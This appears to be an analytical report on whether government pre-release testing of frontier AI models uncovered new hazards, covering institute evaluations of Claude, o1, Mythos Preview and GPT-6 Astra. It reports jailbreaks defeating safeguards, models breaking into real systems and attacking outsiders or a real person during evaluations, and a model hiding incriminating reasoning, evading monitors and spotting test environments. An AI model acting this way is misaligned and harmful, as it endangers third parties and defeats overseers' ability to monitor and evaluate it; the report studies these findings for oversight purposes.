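US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises tests of biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 tests did not cover safeguards. The table gives the main scores outside biology, next to the highest score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

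| Test | Institute | New model | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: 40 public hacking puzzles | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude: apprentice-level hacking puzzles | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Claude: improving other AI models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Claude: software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| Claude: general reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |
| o1: 40 public hacking puzzles | US | 45% | 35% |
| o1: non-expert hacking puzzles | UK | 79% | 90% |
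| o1: apprentice-level hacking puzzles | UK | 36% | 46% |

Neither model was a large advance in hacking. o1 solved three public puzzles that no other model could, all in cryptography, but its score on AISI's own puzzles was within the margin of error of older models' scores. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent in its summary but 36 per cent in its detailed results. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

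The American institute tested Claude's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude scored well below human experts on every kind of question except those about reading tables from scientific papers, according to the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). With software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. This was an early sign that a general model could do more with existing software than it could alone, which is how a derivative hazard arises. But the researchers tested Claude with tools because they already suspected that tools would help.

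The most worrying result came from the safeguard tests, in which publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. The institutes called this weakness consistent with earlier research on other models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the findings raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The institutes' summary does not mention any change Anthropic made in response.

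Therefore, specialists already suspected every hazard the two reports disclosed. AISI withheld its own biology findings from both, so the public cannot tell whether they included a new hazard. The tests were also short, and the early version of o1 had trouble using tools. The results remain useful as a baseline for later models. In late 2024 the best models solved fewer than half of AISI's apprentice-level puzzles even with ten attempts at each, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level ones.

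### Six later cases

Governments published most of their later results after release, which can make it hard to tell when the tests took place. AISI's protocol-writing result came out in December 2025, in a report on models released by October, and it is unclear whether AISI ran the study before any of those releases. *ReproBAIT* used the strongest models already available that would attempt the task, and AISI announced the results on 26 October 2026.

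The first completion of The Last Ones is harder to date, because AISI published it after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not say when it ran the test. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had an early internal version of the model and a much stronger one that its partners received on 7 April. AISI's first result seems to come from the early version, so AISI probably had access before the announcement. The published score therefore understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

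Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published the result on 1 December. It is unclear whether AISI first ran GPT-6 Astra on the range before OpenAI released that model on 3 September. The July incident happened more than six weeks after the release of Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of the attacks.

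| Case | New hazard? | Found before release? | Confirmed outside the test? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol writing | No, AISI measured a known concern | Unclear | Partly: another study found gains on computer tasks, but a laboratory trial found no significant benefit | AISI shares such findings privately, with no known result |
| *ReproBAIT* | Suspected, but apparently never tested before | No | Not publicly | No known change by toolmakers |
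| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | No, but a new level of skill | Before public release, probably before partners had it | Partly: real attackers now use AI agents against familiar weaknesses | Anthropic had already restricted the model; AISI advised defenders |
| Zero Energy | No, but a new level of skill | Yes for GPT-6.2 Astra, unclear for GPT-6 Astra | Partly: Irregular also found a large jump, but no comparable real attack is publicly known | The NCSC called for faster action; OpenAI had already rated the models "Critical" |
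| July 2026 incident | Partly: OpenAI had just disclosed a similar attack | No | Yes, at other laboratories | AISI rebuilt its test environment |
| Kimi K3 | No, closed models had already done the same | After the online launch, before the deadline for the weights | Partly: attackers use capable open models | Moonshot released the weights anyway |

None of the six cases gets a clear yes to every question. In four of them, testers measured how far a known danger had grown. These measurements can be very useful to someone deciding how quickly to repair a network, but they do not show that testing AI models uncovers unknown dangers in other technologies.

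*ReproBAIT* best fits the claim that testing has found new hazards in the technologies AI enables, because it concerned biological software rather than the AI models' own behaviour. Muthupandiyan and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether AI agents could recreate such software, but GovAI had already described much of the danger.

The July incident comes closest to a new hazard that someone later confirmed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. AISI was therefore one of several laboratories to come across the problem. It later made a more original finding, that Mythos 5 would keep attacking a person despite plenty of evidence that the person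 was real, though this hazard lies in the agent rather than in another technology.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic, not a government, raised the alarm about Mythos Preview. The company announced that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic restricted access the same day, before AISI had published anything. AISI may have influenced the decision privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

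AISI did add an outside check on a claim that was also good advertising. It also showed that GPT-5.5 did as well on The Last Ones as the early version of Mythos Preview, so the danger was not limited to one company's product. Mythos Preview was a large advance, but it continued a known trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026.

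In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure the size of the step. It combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The review also explains part of the public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and those two were about equally good.

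Most of those tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws that became public was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. If organisations spend three times as much on searching and each dollar finds as many flaws as before, the count triples even if the model is no better.

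Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. That would still help, because people have to check what the model reports.

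State testing contributed to this review through Epoch AI's index, which includes AISI's puzzles and cyber ranges. The ranges were among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most. However, Epoch AI could not use the result from Cooling Tower, because AISI had published how many attempts succeeded but not the average progress.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also found its model's most dangerous abilities before any government reported them. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get this rating. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on advanced hacking work.

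OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer browser flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, led by outside experts or staff, Astra found more unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

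Irregular, the private firm, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation, which used 226 tasks on real software and devices at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 86 tasks (38 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). Irregular reports that Astra discovered several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database and one that let a phone app change text messages it had permission only to read. OpenAI and Irregular said they were reporting the flaws to the people responsible for the affected products.

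These flaws are the clearest published examples of previously unknown hazards in other technologies found by testing an AI model. They were in products people use, and the makers could repair them. But a company and its private evaluator found them. The nearest government equivalent is CAISI's discovery of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, though those were in an AI product that was already on sale.

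Irregular and OpenAI described Astra's limits somewhat differently. Irregular said that it did not see Astra successfully attack fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the tasks in Irregular's highest category. OpenAI said that Astra could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The difference may come from which targets each organisation chose and what it counts as hardened.

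Zero Energy gave OpenAI's view some independent support three months later. It did not fully settle the matter, since AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details and used software updates from before September 2026, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The goal was also limited to taking administrative control of one part of the network. Still, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the testers had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

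State testing added most on a different question, whether Astra would attack outsiders without permission. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulations, published on 28 September, Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That result is hard to interpret because Astra often remarked that AISI's simulation was fabricated, though a model could recognise a company's simulation too. An official who had read only OpenAI's account would have had no reason to doubt it.

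OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. So developers do sometimes publish unwelcome results. Outside tests are still useful because even an honest developer's own tests can miss something.

### Do testers find only what they look for?

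Sceptics of such testing can argue that a test finds only what its designers built it to find. The o1 report partly supports this. AISI had no automated tests of whether o1 could deceive people to get into a system, or of its knowledge of critical infrastructure. Only two of the hacking puzzles were expert level, and none required the skill of a government's hackers. If o1 had been unusually capable in any of these areas, the test would probably not have revealed it.

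Testers can look for new hazards by giving a model a goal without deciding how it should succeed. Irregular does this in *FrontierCyber*, its set of tests on real systems, where nobody plants flaws or tells the model where to look. AISI did something similar in Zero Energy. Both revealed things their designers had not put there. But somebody still chose the target and the goal, so the method is much better at finding new routes to a known harm than at finding a new kind of harm.

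A hazard that turns out smaller than expected is also a discovery. Specialists predicted that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial, but only about 5 per cent did. Testing bodies could make both kinds of surprise easier to recognise by recording forecasts before each test, since almost any result looks obvious afterwards without them.

Epoch AI's review found no public test that was still hard enough to measure how well leading models find flaws in source code, although that ability was half of what Anthropic had claimed. The most-tested skills may be the ones that are easiest to score.

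### Secret results

Testers may have found important hazards and kept them secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how much they have discovered, especially in biology. Outsiders also can't check testers' claims, because a programme that had found ten unknown hazards could publish the same reports as one that had found none.

It is reasonable to keep the details secret, because publishing the biology results that AISI left out in 2024 might help an attacker, and ministers and cleared officials can still read them. But taxpayers then have no way to judge whether the programme works. A testing body could let a parliamentary committee with access to secrets apply the four questions to unpublished cases and publish only the totals. An attacker would learn very little from a statement that testers had found three hazards nobody had described before and that someone had acted on two.

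### Harms that rarely happen

Someone who forecasts biological attacks may wait decades for a single event to learn from, whereas a weather forecaster can learn from the next day's weather. Suppose experts disagree about whether the chance of a serious attack is 1 or 3 per cent a year (both figures are invented). The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90 per cent under the lower estimate (0.99 to the power of ten) and about 74 per cent under the higher one. Ten quiet years would therefore be only 1.2 times as likely under the lower estimate, which hardly helps in choosing between the two, even though one risk is three times the other.

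Researchers can get some feedback by checking each step separately, as Active Site did with laboratory work. These checks can show that a written test overstates what people can do in practice, but not how many people will try.

Real cyber attacks are common enough to provide better feedback, but the evidence from them still arrives late and is hard to interpret. On 22 September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts still had not seen one. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This later evidence supports AISI's warning about weakly defended networks better than it supports the Zero Energy result, because the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and often cheap open models.

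### The limits of testing before release

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. The report adds that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

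This is a strong objection to treating a good result as permission to release a model, but a weaker one to testing itself. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has still shown that it can do it, so the gap matters most when testers find nothing.

The best way to check is to keep testing after release and compare the results with what users and attackers do. In 2024, the British and American institutes said they expected users to find ways to get more from Claude than a short test had revealed, and they planned longer tests after release where their agreements allowed. Tests after release come too late for open-weight models, so testing those models before release matters more, even though it is less reliable.
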